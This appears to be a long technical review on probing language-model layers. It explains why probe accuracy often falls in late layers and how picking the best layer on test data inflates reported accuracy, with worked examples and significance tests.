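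Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, describe a token's state as having two roles, predicting the output at its own position and helping to build the states of other tokens. The second role fades gradually with depth. Csordás and colleagues, as cited by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, observed that computation shifts around the middle of the network from serving future tokens to serving the current one.

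Training doesn't reward keeping a topic in the last state once it stops helping to predict the next token, and it may also penalize keeping it. The unembedding of Llama 3.1 8B has about 128,000 rows, while each state has only 4,096 numbers, so a component in almost any direction will change some of the logits. If a leftover sports component raises the logit of "goal" by 1, it multiplies the odds of "goal" against unaffected words by about 2.7, even where the next word has to be "the".

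Late blocks could prevent this by adding the opposite of the topic component, which would erase it. They could instead add a much larger component for the prediction, so that the topic makes up only a small share of the state after the final normalization.

### A property can remain in the stream and be hard to read

Each block adds to the residual stream instead of overwriting it, so a component that encodes the topic remains unless a later block cancels it. But a probe can fail to find the component even when it is still there.

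Suppose each state consists of two numbers. The topic number is +0.5 for texts about sport and −0.5 for texts about politics in every layer. The next-word number is positive if the next word will probably be a noun and negative if it will probably be a verb. Across all texts, it is unrelated to the topic. Its size is 0.5 in a middle layer and 4 in a late one.

A researcher trains a probe on eight texts, four per topic. By chance, a noun comes next in three of the four sports texts but in only one of the four politics texts. The probe is a logistic regression that minimizes

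(sum of the eight prediction losses) + ½ · (w1² + w2²)

where w1 is the weight on the topic number and w2 the weight on the next-word number. This is the same penalty strength as in Odonnat and colleagues' text benchmark. A positive score means that the probe labels the text as sport.

| | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the topic number | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Size of the next-word number | 0.5 | 4 |
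| Weight on the topic, w1 | 1.28 | 1.15 |
| Weight on the next word, w2 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Score of a sports text before a noun | 0.88 | 1.41 |
| Score of a sports text before a verb | 0.40 | −0.26 |
| Accuracy on new texts | 100% | 50% |

The topic number is just as informative in the late layer, but the probe mislabels every sports text that precedes a verb and every politics text that precedes a noun. The penalty discourages large weights, and the topic number is so small that the probe would need a large weight to use it alone. The next-word number is eight times larger than before, so even with a small weight it shifts the score by 0.83 in one direction or the other, compared with 0.58 for the topic.

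An unlucky sample like this is common, since with eight texts the two numbers agree or disagree at least this often by chance about 29% of the time. With 80 training texts in the same proportions, the penalty would matter less and the probe would label every new text correctly. Standardizing the two numbers would also fix the problem here, but it would help less in a real model, where the topic and the prediction are both spread over thousands of coordinates. Rescaling each state to length 1, as the final normalization roughly does, would not help, because it shrinks the late layer's topic number to 0.12.

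This swamping should matter most in benchmarks that train on 8 to 16 texts per label. It can't be the whole explanation for truth probes, because Wu and Wei trained theirs on 100,000 statements and the last layer still did worse than the best one at every model size.

### Three objectives on the same architecture

Voita and colleagues tested whether the training objective determines what late layers contain. They trained three six-layer transformers with the same data, architecture and initial weights. One learned to translate English into German, another to predict the next token, and the third to restore masked tokens, as BERT does.

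To estimate how much a state reveals about its input token, they collected 5 million states of the 1,000 most frequent tokens at each layer and sorted them into 10,000 clusters. If knowing a state's cluster narrows down which token went in, the layer retains information about that token. They used the same method for the token the model had to predict.

| Objective | Use of the top layer | Information about the input token |
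|---|---|---|
| Next token | predicts the following token | falls steadily with depth |
| Hidden tokens | predicts the token at the same position | falls, then recovers in the top two layers |
| Translation | supplies a separate decoder | falls much less |

In the next-token model, information about the following token rose as information about the input token fell. In the hidden-token model, information about the input token fell and then recovered. This recovery is the most informative result, because that model has to output the token at the same position. The information can come back because attention supplies it from the surrounding tokens. The top layer of the translation model makes no predictions itself, and a decoder can draw on all of its states, so keeping the details of the input is more useful there.

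In another test, Voita and colleagues checked whether states that lie close together share a property. The property most relevant to probing is the supertag, a grammatical label that describes how a word combines with the words to its left and right. In the next-token model, the part of the label about the left context became more prominent over the lower layers, then faded as the part about the right context formed. Many probe curves show the same rise and fall.

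The results held for two language pairs, several amounts of data and different initial weights, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But changing the objective also changed the available context, since the next-token model had only the preceding words while the other two had the whole sentence. Clusters and nearest neighbours also depend on whichever features contribute most to the distance between states. In the numerical example, late-layer clusters would separate nouns from verbs and lose the topic, even though the topic number had not changed. The experiment therefore shows which features dominate each layer more clearly than it shows what a linear probe could recover.

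Six-layer models from 2019 are also very different from current ones, but Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Learning is Forgetting* that the general principle still applies. They followed OLMo2 7B, a language model with public training checkpoints, through pretraining. Its states first gained information about the upcoming text, then lost information about the preceding text that did not help predict what came next. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters had difficulty reaching this second stage. Conklin and colleagues averaged their estimates over all layers, so the results show how much a model discards overall, but not whether the loss happens in the late layers.

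### Where the prediction forms

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) divides a language model's work into four stages. The paper studies GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Stage | Approximate location | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Combining tokens into words and names | first layers | attention goes mostly to nearby tokens; removing the first layer ruins the output |
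| Building features | up to about halfway | little progress toward the final prediction; other studies' probes improve here |
| Forming the prediction | from about halfway | neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
| Sharpening the prediction | last few layers | neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them |

Only part of this evidence comes from interventions. Lad and colleagues deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones, then compared the output with that of the intact model. After most changes, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. Changing the first layer did much more damage in every model family, as did swapping the last two layers in Pythia. GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions when its last two layers were swapped.

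These experiments measure how much the output depends on a layer and its position. The researchers did not train probes on the altered models, so the results don't show what information the layer holds.

The evidence for the last two stages is correlational. One method was the logit lens, which applies the model's unembedding to an intermediate state to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. These predictions came little closer to the model's final prediction over roughly the first half of the network, then converged on it quickly.

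The other method classified neurons in the feedforward networks. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Multiplying that vector by the unembedding gives the neuron's effect on every token's logit. A prediction neuron strongly raises the logits of a few tokens, and a suppression neuron strongly lowers them. Prediction neurons appeared around the model's midpoint and were most common at about 85% of its depth. Suppression neurons were most common in the final layers.

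Lad and colleagues suggest that suppression neurons may delete features the model no longer needs. If a model represents sport partly by raising the logits of words such as "goal" and "match", lowering those logits would also remove evidence of the topic. But they acknowledge that these neurons could equally rule out invalid words or correct overconfidence. In some Pythia models, the prediction became less certain in the last layers, which fits a correction for overconfidence. Switching off the suppression neurons and retraining a topic probe would help distinguish these possibilities.

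The size of the feedforward networks' outputs also fits the swamping account well. In all 11 models tested, these outputs grew with depth and were largest in the final layers. Late blocks therefore make big additions to the stream at the same depths where the prediction takes shape, much like the growing next-word number in the example.

### Probe accuracy and the model's own answers

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared a linear probe with the logit lens, which reads the model's own predictions from each layer. On ARC Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the probe did best between 25% and 75% of depth and then declined. The logit lens gave almost the opposite curve. In the larger models, its accuracy was nearly flat until about halfway and then rose until the last layer.

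An intermediate state might contain the answer in a form that the final unembedding cannot use, in which case the logit lens would underestimate how much information the middle layers contain. In a check on three models, a tuned lens, which learns a separate translation for each layer, produced much the same curves.

The last layer is best for answering a question but worse for a probe on that question because the two methods use the state differently. To answer, the model assigns a probability to the words of each option, while the probe has to predict a fixed label with one linear boundary. A state can therefore be excellent for choosing the next word of the right answer but poorly arranged for predicting a label such as "option 3".

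Part of the probe's decline may come from using one learning rate for every layer. The vectors of ordinary tokens start to grow around 40% to 60% of the way through the model and become much longer toward the end, and a learning rate that suits short vectors may not suit long ones.

Their explanation for both curves is a three-phase account of the network:

- From 0% to about 20% of depth, attention is spread widely and tokens exchange information.
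- From about 20% to 85%, the first token has an extremely long vector, many attention heads focus on it, and ordinary tokens exchange less information.
- From about 85% to the end, the lengths become more equal, and attention turns to specific positions such as the previous token.

In their view, the middle phase compresses the text into a few important directions, which helps probes, and the last phase expands it again with details about particular tokens. They tested part of this by removing the first feedforward network's contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B. That token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, attention no longer focused on it, and the entropy of the states stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

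The long first-token vector therefore causes the drop in entropy in that model. Whether it helps probes is a separate matter, and the researchers did not measure probe accuracy after the intervention. Their own mathematics gives a reason for doubt. If c is the squared length of the first token's vector divided by the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, then a single direction accounts for at least

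c / (c + 1)

of the total. With 99 ordinary vectors of length 1 and a first vector of length 1,000, c is about 10,100 and the share is at least 99.99%. A probe on the last token reads one of the other 99 states, so the low entropy of the whole text says almost nothing about how easy its state is to read.

The boundary at 85% matches the depth where Lad and colleagues found prediction neurons most common. The two accounts differ on the middle of the network, where Lad and colleagues place a transition near 50%, inside what Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues treat as a single phase. These percentages are useful as rough descriptions, but they are not established boundaries for choosing a layer.

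### Mismatch between pretraining and probe data

The main rival explanation is distribution shift. Late layers may learn features that suit the pretraining data but work poorly on other inputs. Odonnat and colleagues note related findings about networks trained to classify, where the final layers tend to pull all examples of a class toward a single point and late layers can compress information that earlier layers had already made linearly readable. Both effects help with the original classes but can hurt performance on new data.

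In image models tested on 18 datasets, the gain from reading the best location instead of the last layer rose with the last layer's average error, with a rank correlation of 0.87. This is weaker evidence than the correlation suggests, because a last layer that is already 99% accurate leaves almost nothing to gain.

The pattern looks different when the gains are measured as a share of the last layer's errors. In the ViT with 307 million parameters, probing at the best location removed about half of those errors on Flowers102 and EuroSAT, two of the easiest datasets. It removed 7% on Quickdraw's line drawings and 3% on RxRx1, the hardest dataset. The gains also reflect the choice among eight points within each block, so they don't isolate the effect of depth.

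The experiment in which the best layer moved earlier as images became more damaged avoids this problem, because it tracks the best layer's position rather than its gain. But the damaged images differed from both the pretraining images and the images used to train the probes. Earlier layers may do better because their probes transfer better from clean to damaged images, even if late layers would work well for a probe trained on damaged ones.

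Odonnat and colleagues removed that second mismatch in their fine-tuning experiment by training and testing each probe on images from the same dataset. The four datasets were Flowers102, CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs), and two versions of CIFAR-10, one with altered contrast and one with added speckle noise.

Fine-tuning the ViT on these images removed the late decline, but this does not favour data mismatch over the training objective as the explanation, because fine-tuning changed both. It exposed the network to the new images and trained it to predict the same labels as the probe. Either change could have made the last layers the best place to read those labels.

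A fairer test would continue the original training on the new data without using the probe's labels. For a language model, that would mean further training on next-token prediction with texts like those in the probe's dataset. The likely cause of the late decline would be the mismatch between the original training data and the probe's data if the decline disappeared, and the training objective if it remained.

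Data mismatch alone does not seem to explain why the last layer does worse in language models. Wu and Wei used short factual sentences of a kind common on the web, and the last layer still did worse on them. Even for image models, Odonnat and colleagues call their findings observational, because the models differ in architecture, objective and data.

### A test in diffusion language models

Most of the evidence so far concerns what late layers contain. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific mechanism in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*. Under their compression hypothesis, late layers shift states toward the directions of output tokens and make other information harder for a linear probe to read.

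The study covers six diffusion language models that write code. Such a model starts with a partly masked text and revises it over several steps, instead of writing from left to right. The probe predicts whether a program will pass its tests. Its AUROC compares only attempts at the same problem, so recognizing that a problem is easy doesn't raise the score.

The researchers tested the hypothesis on DiffuCoder-7B, where the probe's AUROC barely declined, from 0.842 at the best layer to 0.838 at the last block. They also split each state into a part within the 64 leading directions of the output vocabulary and a part outside them.

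| Part of the state | Best layer | Last block |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 0.842 | 0.838 |
| Within the 64 vocabulary directions | 0.781 | 0.741 |
| Outside them | 0.829 | 0.811 |

The part outside the main vocabulary directions lost only 0.018 in the last block, less than the part inside. It should have become much less useful if the block had compressed the information into those directions. A small nonlinear probe also did no better than the best linear one. Miglani and colleagues conclude that these tests do not support the hypothesis.

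The result is weak evidence about models whose last layer does get worse, because DiffuCoder's did not. AUROC did fall in two of the other models, tested on a separate set of 399 slightly altered programs. It dropped from 0.800 at the best layer to 0.684 at the last block in LLaDA-flash, and from 0.730 to 0.609 in Stable-DiffCoder. Applying the final normalization recovered only 0.01 to 0.02. The researchers did not repeat the vocabulary test on these two models, where it would have been more informative.

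The DiffuCoder figures are also imprecise because they come from 95 attempts at 19 problems. A comparison with 64 random directions would make the split easier to interpret. A state in a model of this size usually has thousands of dimensions, so it is unsurprising that most of the information lies outside any particular 64 directions.

Diffusion models are an awkward test of the argument about next-token prediction because their last state predicts the token at its own position, as in Voita and colleagues' hidden-token model. Late layers that recover a program's exact tokens could keep its correctness readable, since changing "<" to "<=" can make a program fail. That might explain why DiffuCoder's results stay flat in the last layers, but not why the other two models' results drop.

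Next-token training also doesn't always produce an early peak. In Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes from left to right, the correctness probe did best near the end of the network. This is a weak counterexample, because the best AUROC was only 0.677 and the comparison with DiffuCoder involves different training and different programs.

### Which parts of the explanation hold up

The architecture of a standard decoder-only model guarantees that the final-layer state at each position affects only the prediction of the next token. There is also good evidence that states become more closely tied to the output with depth. Voita and colleagues showed this by changing the training objective, and the logit lens shows the prediction forming late in many larger models.

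The evidence linking this shift to probe accuracy is weaker. The experiments that deleted layers, swapped them or shortened the first token's vector did not measure probe accuracy afterwards. Fine-tuning did change which layers probes worked best on, but this was shown only in an image model, and the data and the objective changed at the same time. Data mismatch probably contributes to the decline in probe accuracy in the late layers of image models, but its role in language models is largely untested.

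The explanation fits two results it was not designed for. Probes can still read inflection and the remaining length of an answer in the last layers, and both properties help a model predict the next token. But such examples are easy to find after the fact, because almost any property helps a little with that prediction. A proper test would first measure how much each property improves next-token prediction, then check whether probe accuracy declines less in late layers for the properties that help more.

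When a probe gets worse in late layers, it is also unclear what happened to the property it reads. Larger components of the activation may swamp the property, or late blocks may cancel it or re-encode it in a form that no linear boundary separates. A researcher can tell these cases apart with fairly little compute by retraining the last layer's probe.

| What happened to the property | Last-layer gap with many more labels | Last-layer gap with a small nonlinear probe as well |
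|---|---|---|
| Larger components swamped it | closes | stays closed |
| Late blocks re-encoded it | remains | closes |
| Late blocks cancelled it | remains | remains |

Real models may combine swamping, re-encoding and removal. The distinction matters most when only the last layer is available, because more labels or a larger probe can make up for swamping or re-encoding, but neither can recover information the model has removed.

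## How choosing the best layer on test data inflates accuracy

Many reported gains over the last layer are oracle gains, measured at the layer that scored best on the test data. Choosing a layer this way inflates its reported score on average, even if the probes never saw the test data during training. It also makes the chosen layer appear better than the last layer when the two are equally good. With 32 equally good layers and 200 test prompts, the chosen layer would beat the last layer by about 2 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on how often the layers' probes make the same mistakes.

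### Why the highest test score is too high

Suppose a researcher has trained one probe per layer. Each probe has a true score μ(l), the accuracy it would reach on an unlimited supply of new examples from the same source as the test set. Its score on the actual test set is

X(l) = μ(l) + e(l)

where e(l) is sampling error. For a single layer fixed in advance, this error averages zero over possible test sets, so the test score is a fair estimate.

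Now let k be the layer with the highest true score. In any test set, the highest test score is at least as high as layer k's, because layer k is one of the candidates. Taking averages over test sets gives

E[max X(l)] ≥ E[X(k)] = μ(k) = max μ(l)

so the highest test score overstates even the best layer's true score, unless layer k comes first or ties every time. The layer that wins does so partly because its error happened to be positive. If s is the winning layer, the selection optimism is

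optimism = E[X(s) − μ(s)] = E[e(s)]

The optimism is often larger than the overstatement of the best layer's score, because the winner may not be the best layer.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, give a simple version of the argument. If K settings are equally good and their estimates have independent errors, each as likely to be too high as too low, then at least one estimate is too favourable with probability 1 − (1/2)^K. This probability is 75% for two settings, 97% for five, and nearly 100% for 32 layers.

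### An upper limit on the bias

For accuracy, there is a limit on the optimism that holds whatever the layers' true scores are. Each test example contributes either 0 or 1 to the score. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about bounded quantities, then implies that for n independent test examples and any positive number t,

E[exp(t · e(l))] ≤ exp(t² / 8n)

The exponential of the largest error is no greater than the sum of the exponentials of all L errors. Since the exponential function curves upward, it follows that

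exp(t · E[max e(l)]) ≤ E[exp(t · max e(l))] ≤ L · exp(t² / 8n)

Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[max e(l)] ≤ (ln L) / t + t / 8n

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(8n · ln L). The winning layer's error can't exceed the largest error, so

optimism ≤ √(ln L / 2n)

This requires the test examples, but not the layers, to be independent. With 32 layers and 200 examples, the limit is √(3.47 / 400), or 9.3 points. Doubling the number of layers raises the limit only to 10.2 points, while quadrupling the number of test examples halves it.

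### Thirty-two layers that are all 80% accurate

The limit covers the worst case, so a typical sweep should have a smaller bias. Take 32 layers whose probes are all truly 80% accurate, tested on 200 prompts. The standard error of each score is

√(0.8 · 0.2 / 200) = 0.028

or 2.8 points. If the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest of the 32 would lie on average 2.07 standard errors above the mean. That is 5.9 points, so the best layer would be expected to read about 86%.

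In a real sweep, a prompt that misleads the probe at layer 15 will probably mislead the one at layer 16 too. A simple way to include this is to give all the errors the same correlation ρ by splitting each one into a shared part and a part of its own:

e(l) = 0.028 · (√ρ · z(shared) + √(1−ρ) · z(l))

where every z is an independent draw from a standard bell curve. The shared part moves all 32 scores up or down together, so it has no influence on which layer wins, and it averages zero. Only the layers' own parts contribute to the bias:

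optimism = 2.07 · 0.028 · √(1−ρ)

At a correlation of 0.9, the bias is 5.9 · 0.316 = 1.9 points. With 2,000 prompts, the standard error falls to 0.9 points and the bias to 0.6 points.

| Correlation between layers | Prompts out of 200 that only one of two layers gets right | Optimism, 200 prompts | Optimism, 2,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 5.9 points | 1.9 points |
| 0.5 | 32 | 4.1 points | 1.3 points |
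| 0.9 | 6 | 1.9 points | 0.6 points |

Readers can estimate the correlation in a real sweep by counting the prompts on which two probes disagree and comparing that share with the second column. Two 80% accurate probes with correlation ρ disagree on a share 2 · 0.8 · 0.2 · (1−ρ) of the prompts. Using one correlation for all pairs is a simplification, since probes on layers 15 and 16 will usually agree more often than probes on layers 2 and 30.

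These figures are averages, and a single sweep can underestimate accuracy. At a correlation of 0.9, the best layer's measured accuracy is below 80% in roughly a quarter of test sets, because the error shared across layers can be negative. Varma and Simon's near certainty depends on the errors being independent.

### A gain over the last layer that does not exist

The last layer is fixed before anyone looks at the scores, so its expected test score in this example is its true score of 80%. The expected gain of the best layer over it is therefore

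E[X(s) − X(32)] = E[max X(l)] − 80%

which is exactly the optimism, because all layers have the same true score. A researcher would expect to find a middle or early layer beating the last one by 5.9 points with independent errors, or by 1.9 points at a correlation of 0.9. Every bit of that gain would be spurious.

Repeating the sweep on more datasets does not reduce the bias if the researcher picks a new best layer for each. Picking the layer with the highest test score can raise the reported accuracy but never lower it, so averaging over more datasets gives a more precise estimate that is still too high. Choosing one layer by its average score over all datasets, as Odonnat and colleagues did, reduces the bias because the choice rests on many more test examples.

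### What makes the bias larger or smaller

A large bias comes mainly from a small test set. Varma and Simon simulated 40 samples with 6,000 measurements each, in two groups that did not differ, so every classifier had a true error of 50%. They chose each classifier's settings by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on most of the data and tests on the rest. The lowest cross-validated error averaged 37.8% for one type of classifier and 41.7% for another. With real data, the 12-point improvement over guessing could easily have been mistaken for a real effect.

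The effective sample size can also be smaller than the number of prompts. If a test set contains several rewordings of each prompt, they are not independent, and n is closer to the number of original prompts. For balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, the standard error depends mostly on the size of the rarer class. With 10 positive and 190 negative examples and 80% accuracy on both, the standard error is 6.5 points, compared with 2.8 if the 200 examples were split evenly.

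*PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that call tools, chooses its layers by balanced accuracy and warns that the best layer's score does not account for the search across layers. In one of its checks, 3,491 of 10,000 random resamples of the data contained only one class. That is about the share expected if the rarer class has only one example or one cluster of related examples.

Searching over token positions, random seeds and regularization settings as well as layers adds candidates. If the errors of any two candidates have a correlation of 0.9, the bias on 200 prompts rises from 1.9 points for 32 candidates to 2.5 for 256 (32 layers at eight positions) and 2.9 for 1,024. The extra candidates may be less correlated than neighbouring layers are, which would raise the bias further. Averaging over seeds instead of taking the best one avoids adding candidates.

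The bias is small when one layer is truly much better than the rest. Suppose one layer has a true accuracy of 85% and the other 31 have a true accuracy of 80%, still with 200 prompts and a correlation of 0.9. The better layer is chosen almost every time, so luck hardly affects the choice and the bias is close to zero. The bias is also small when there are few candidates and they behave alike. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a study of models that predict chemical properties, notes that selection bias may be negligible when researchers compare only a few stable models.

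In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) measured this bias on 13 standard datasets. They chose only two settings of a classifier, either once on all the data or separately within each training portion. Choosing on all the data made the error look lower on every dataset. The difference was 1.2 points on a breast cancer dataset, where three types of classifier were within about 0.2 points of each other when tested fairly. A bias that seems small next to the overall error can thus be several times larger than the differences between the methods being compared.

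### The best score in hindsight and the score of a procedure

"The accuracy of the best layer" can mean the highest score any layer gets on the test data. It can also mean the score that someone deploying a probe can expect on new data, when the layer is chosen without using the test data.

The gap between them is easiest to see when one layer is slightly better than the rest. Suppose that layer's true accuracy is 82% and the other 31 layers have a true accuracy of 80%, with 200 prompts and a correlation of 0.9 as before.

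| Quantity | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| Average highest score on the test data | 82.3% |
| True accuracy of the best layer | 82% |
| Average true accuracy of the layer that wins | 81.1% |

The better layer gets the top test score only slightly more than half the time. On average, that score therefore overstates the better layer's accuracy by 0.3 points, but overstates the chosen layer's accuracy by 1.2. Choosing on a separate validation set of 200 prompts would yield an equally good layer on average, with 81.1% accuracy, and the test data would then give an unbiased estimate of its accuracy.

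According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, the statistician Mervyn Stone was the first to clearly distinguish using cross-validation to choose a model from using it to assess one. Varma and Simon found that repeating the whole choice inside each round of an outer cross-validation removes almost all the bias. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses the layer by cross-validation within the training set, so the choice can't bias results on the evaluation sets.

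Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, turn the distinction into formulas for models of electrical brain recordings. If v is the layer with the highest validation score, they report

R = test score of layer v

G = R − test score of the output layer

penalty = highest test score of any layer − R

Unlike an oracle gain, the gap G can be negative, and it averages zero when all layers are equally good. The penalty can't be negative. Its average equals the selection optimism if the validation and test sets have the same size and source. If the validation set is smaller, the penalty also includes the accuracy lost by choosing a worse layer.

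Searching more candidates can improve the score used for selection while making test accuracy worse. Cawley and Talbot compared a classifier with one scale setting for all input features to a more flexible version with a separate setting for each. The flexible version includes the simple one as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could not do worse. On a heart disease dataset with 13 features, it scored better on the tuning criterion, but its test error was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple version. A sweep over layers alone has far less freedom than tuning 13 scales, but a joint search over layers, positions and settings on a few dozen validation examples comes closer.

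### Detecting a property and measuring how readable it is

Neuroscientists argued over the same problem after Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) criticized "double dipping" in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. Double dipping means using the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it. In their demonstration, they used all the brain scans in a set to select locations that responded to the experiment, before splitting the scans into training and test halves. They then tried to decode what people were seeing and which task they were doing.

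When researchers used the test data to select which locations in the scans to read, accuracy was above 90% for both the category of the picture and the task. It was just as high when they replaced the scans with random numbers. Once they selected the locations independently of the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to 50%. On the real scans, they could still read the category of the picture with about 75% accuracy, but they could not read the task at all.

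A layer sweep inflates accuracy much less than this. The brain study selected which of a great many inputs its classifier combined, whereas a sweep chooses among a few dozen finished probes. With random labels, 200 test prompts and independent errors across layers, the best of 32 layers would score about 57%, not 90%. Double dipping was common, however. Kriegeskorte and colleagues found it in 57 of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008, though they did not conclude that the main claims of all 57 were wrong.

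The harm from choosing a layer on test data depends on the claim being made. *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*, by Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues, presents five researchers' separate answers to the same questions. Martin Lindquist thought it acceptable to report the size of an effect in a selected brain region if the purpose was to detect the effect and the report made the context clear. Edward Vul considered such figures meaningless for inference. Thomas Nichols noted that the bias shrinks to zero as the true effect grows. All five agreed that these figures are not useful measures of an effect's size, but they disagreed about whether to publish them.

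A sweep over layers might be used to claim that a probe can read a property from at least one layer, or that a probe on the chosen layer will be 86% accurate on new data. The highest score in the sweep can support the first claim if the significance test accounts for the search over layers, but the second claim also requires testing the probe on data that wasn't used to choose the layer.

### A significance test for the best layer

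An ordinary test asks whether one layer's score is higher than chance would produce. With 32 layers, one of them will often pass such a test by luck. The matching test compares the highest real score with the highest scores that meaningless labels produce:

1. Run the full sweep on the real labels and record the highest score, T.
2. Shuffle the labels, train new probes on every layer with the same shuffled labels, and record the highest score, T(b).
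3. Repeat this B times, for example 999.
4. Compute p = (1 + number of shuffles with T(b) ≥ T) / (1 + B).

If 20 of 999 shuffled sweeps reach the real maximum, p is 0.021. The method comes from brain imaging, where researchers test many thousands of locations at once. *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (Nichols and Holmes, 2002) is a widely used primer on it. The test records the maximum because at least one location gives a false positive exactly when the highest one passes the threshold, as *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, another imaging paper, explains. In each sweep, every layer gets the same shuffled labels, so the test accounts for how strongly the layers are correlated and is less strict than dividing the significance threshold by 32. The same maxima also give a corrected p-value for each layer, as *Permutation inference for the general linear model*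 describes.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tests probes that predict whether answers to medical questions are correct, using four models and four writing styles. With shuffled training labels, the average AUROC over all layers was 0.488, about the same as guessing. Choosing the best layer raised this to an average of 0.557 over the 16 combinations of model and style, and to 0.622 in one of them. The real labels gave 0.71 to 0.77, so the finding is not in doubt, but a best-layer AUROC of 0.60 would have been very weak evidence despite looking well above chance.

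The probes have to be retrained in every shuffle. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) used simulated data with no real effect to compare retraining with resampling the examples while keeping the trained probe fixed. At a nominal error rate of 5%, the fixed-probe method gave false positives in up to 9% of cases, against about 2% with retraining. Retraining thousands of probes takes little compute because Braun uses ridge regression, whose predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels. The matrix has to be computed only once per layer and split of the data. Braun also describes a version of the maximum test that subtracts a baseline for surface features of the text, but rejects it because the result depended on how many features the baseline had.

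Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, applied the maximum test to the language model Mistral-7B. The score was a correlation between how the model's activations arrange demographic groups and how differently those groups answer opinion surveys. Robbani shuffled the groups 2,000 times and recomputed the score each time for all 1,024 attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention steps. With shuffled groups, the best head's correlation averaged 0.21 to 0.32, depending on the attributes that defined the groups. With the real groups, the best head's correlation was significantly higher for all six pairs of attributes.

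A score can pass the significance test and still be inflated. For groups defined by race and religion, the best head had a correlation of 0.45 and a corrected p-value of 0.0155. When Robbani chose the head on one part of the data and scored it on another, the correlation was only 0.21 to 0.32.

Shuffling labels also does not test whether the best layer beats the last one, because it makes every layer useless. To test this, a researcher can record whether each layer did better or worse than the last layer on each prompt, randomly reverse all of a prompt's differences together, and take the largest average difference over layers. Robbani used this kind of test to compare the effects of changing activations at different layers.

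### Unequal searches

The bias is easy to miss when a study compares two methods, because both may appear to follow the same protocol. Suppose a new probe and an old one are equally good, but the researchers report the new one at its best of 32 layers and the old one at the last layer. With 200 prompts and a correlation of 0.9, the new probe will appear 1.9 points better. If both are tried at 32 layers but the new one is also tried at eight token positions, it will still appear about 0.7 points better.

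Choosing the best layer on test data can also skew comparisons between models of different depths. In preliminary runs for *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), the researchers tested every fourth layer and took the best, which gave an 80-layer model about 20 candidates and a 24-layer model about six. In the worked example, this difference alone would make the deeper model look half a point better, and it could create a false trend with model size. The researchers later switched to 12 evenly spaced layers per model and chose among them on held-out data.

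Robbani compared 1,024 attention heads with 33 states of the residual stream, which is a larger imbalance. The best head beat the best residual state for every pair of attributes, but there were 31 times as many heads to choose from. Robbani therefore chose heads and residual states by the same held-out procedure, and added 1,024 random projections of the residual stream, each with as many dimensions as a head. For groups defined by education and income, the heads' lead shrank from 0.07 to 0.03. For religion and party, the lead remained large. Heads scored 0.44, compared with 0.17 for residual states and 0.18 for random projections, so the larger search can't explain the heads' advantage there.

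Giving each method the same number of candidates doesn't make the comparison completely fair, because the bias also depends on how noisy and how correlated the scores are. Cawley and Talbot examined a common shortcut, which is to tune each classifier on the first five of 100 splits of the data and reuse those settings for all 100. On the heart disease data, the shortcut lowered the apparent error by 1.0 point for one classifier and 0.3 for another. When they varied how noisy the tuning was, the shortcut favoured the noisiest version most, hiding a weakness that a fair test revealed.

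## The size of the selection effect in published probing studies

One study measured this effect directly on 16 language models. Choosing the best layer on the test data raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points on average, depending on the task. The effect was small partly because the study tested about 800 examples per task and tried only 12 layers. Published studies differ widely in how many examples they test and in whether they choose the layer on the data they report.

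### A direct measurement

*Character Information in Language Models* uses probes to recover facts about a word's spelling, such as its last letter, from models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For each of 11 tasks, the researchers split the examples into three folds, with no query word in more than one. At each of 12 evenly spaced layers, from the embedding to the last, they trained probes on two folds at a time and scored them on the third.

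They then calculated the peak, which is the highest accuracy at any layer, and a second accuracy for which they chose each fold's layer by its average accuracy on the other two folds. If layer 20 did best on folds 1 and 2, for example, they used layer 20's accuracy on fold 3. The peak was higher by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. The researchers had decided in advance to restate their preliminary results if the difference exceeded 0.03 and grew with the number of layers in the model, but neither happened.

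This difference approximates the selection optimism. The second method chooses a layer using only two thirds of the answers, so it will sometimes pick a slightly worse one, which widens the difference. The researchers note that the folds are also not completely separate, because the probes that help choose a layer for fold 3 were partly trained on fold 3.

The result fits the theory well. Suppose all 12 layers have a true accuracy of 80%. With 800 examples, the standard error is 1.4 points, and the highest of 12 independent scores is on average 1.63 standard errors, or 2.3 points, above the true accuracy. If the layers' errors have a correlation of 0.9, this gap falls to 0.7 points. On some tasks, chance also had almost no room to raise the highest score. When the prompt asked for a word's first letter, probe accuracy was on average within 0.6 points of the maximum.

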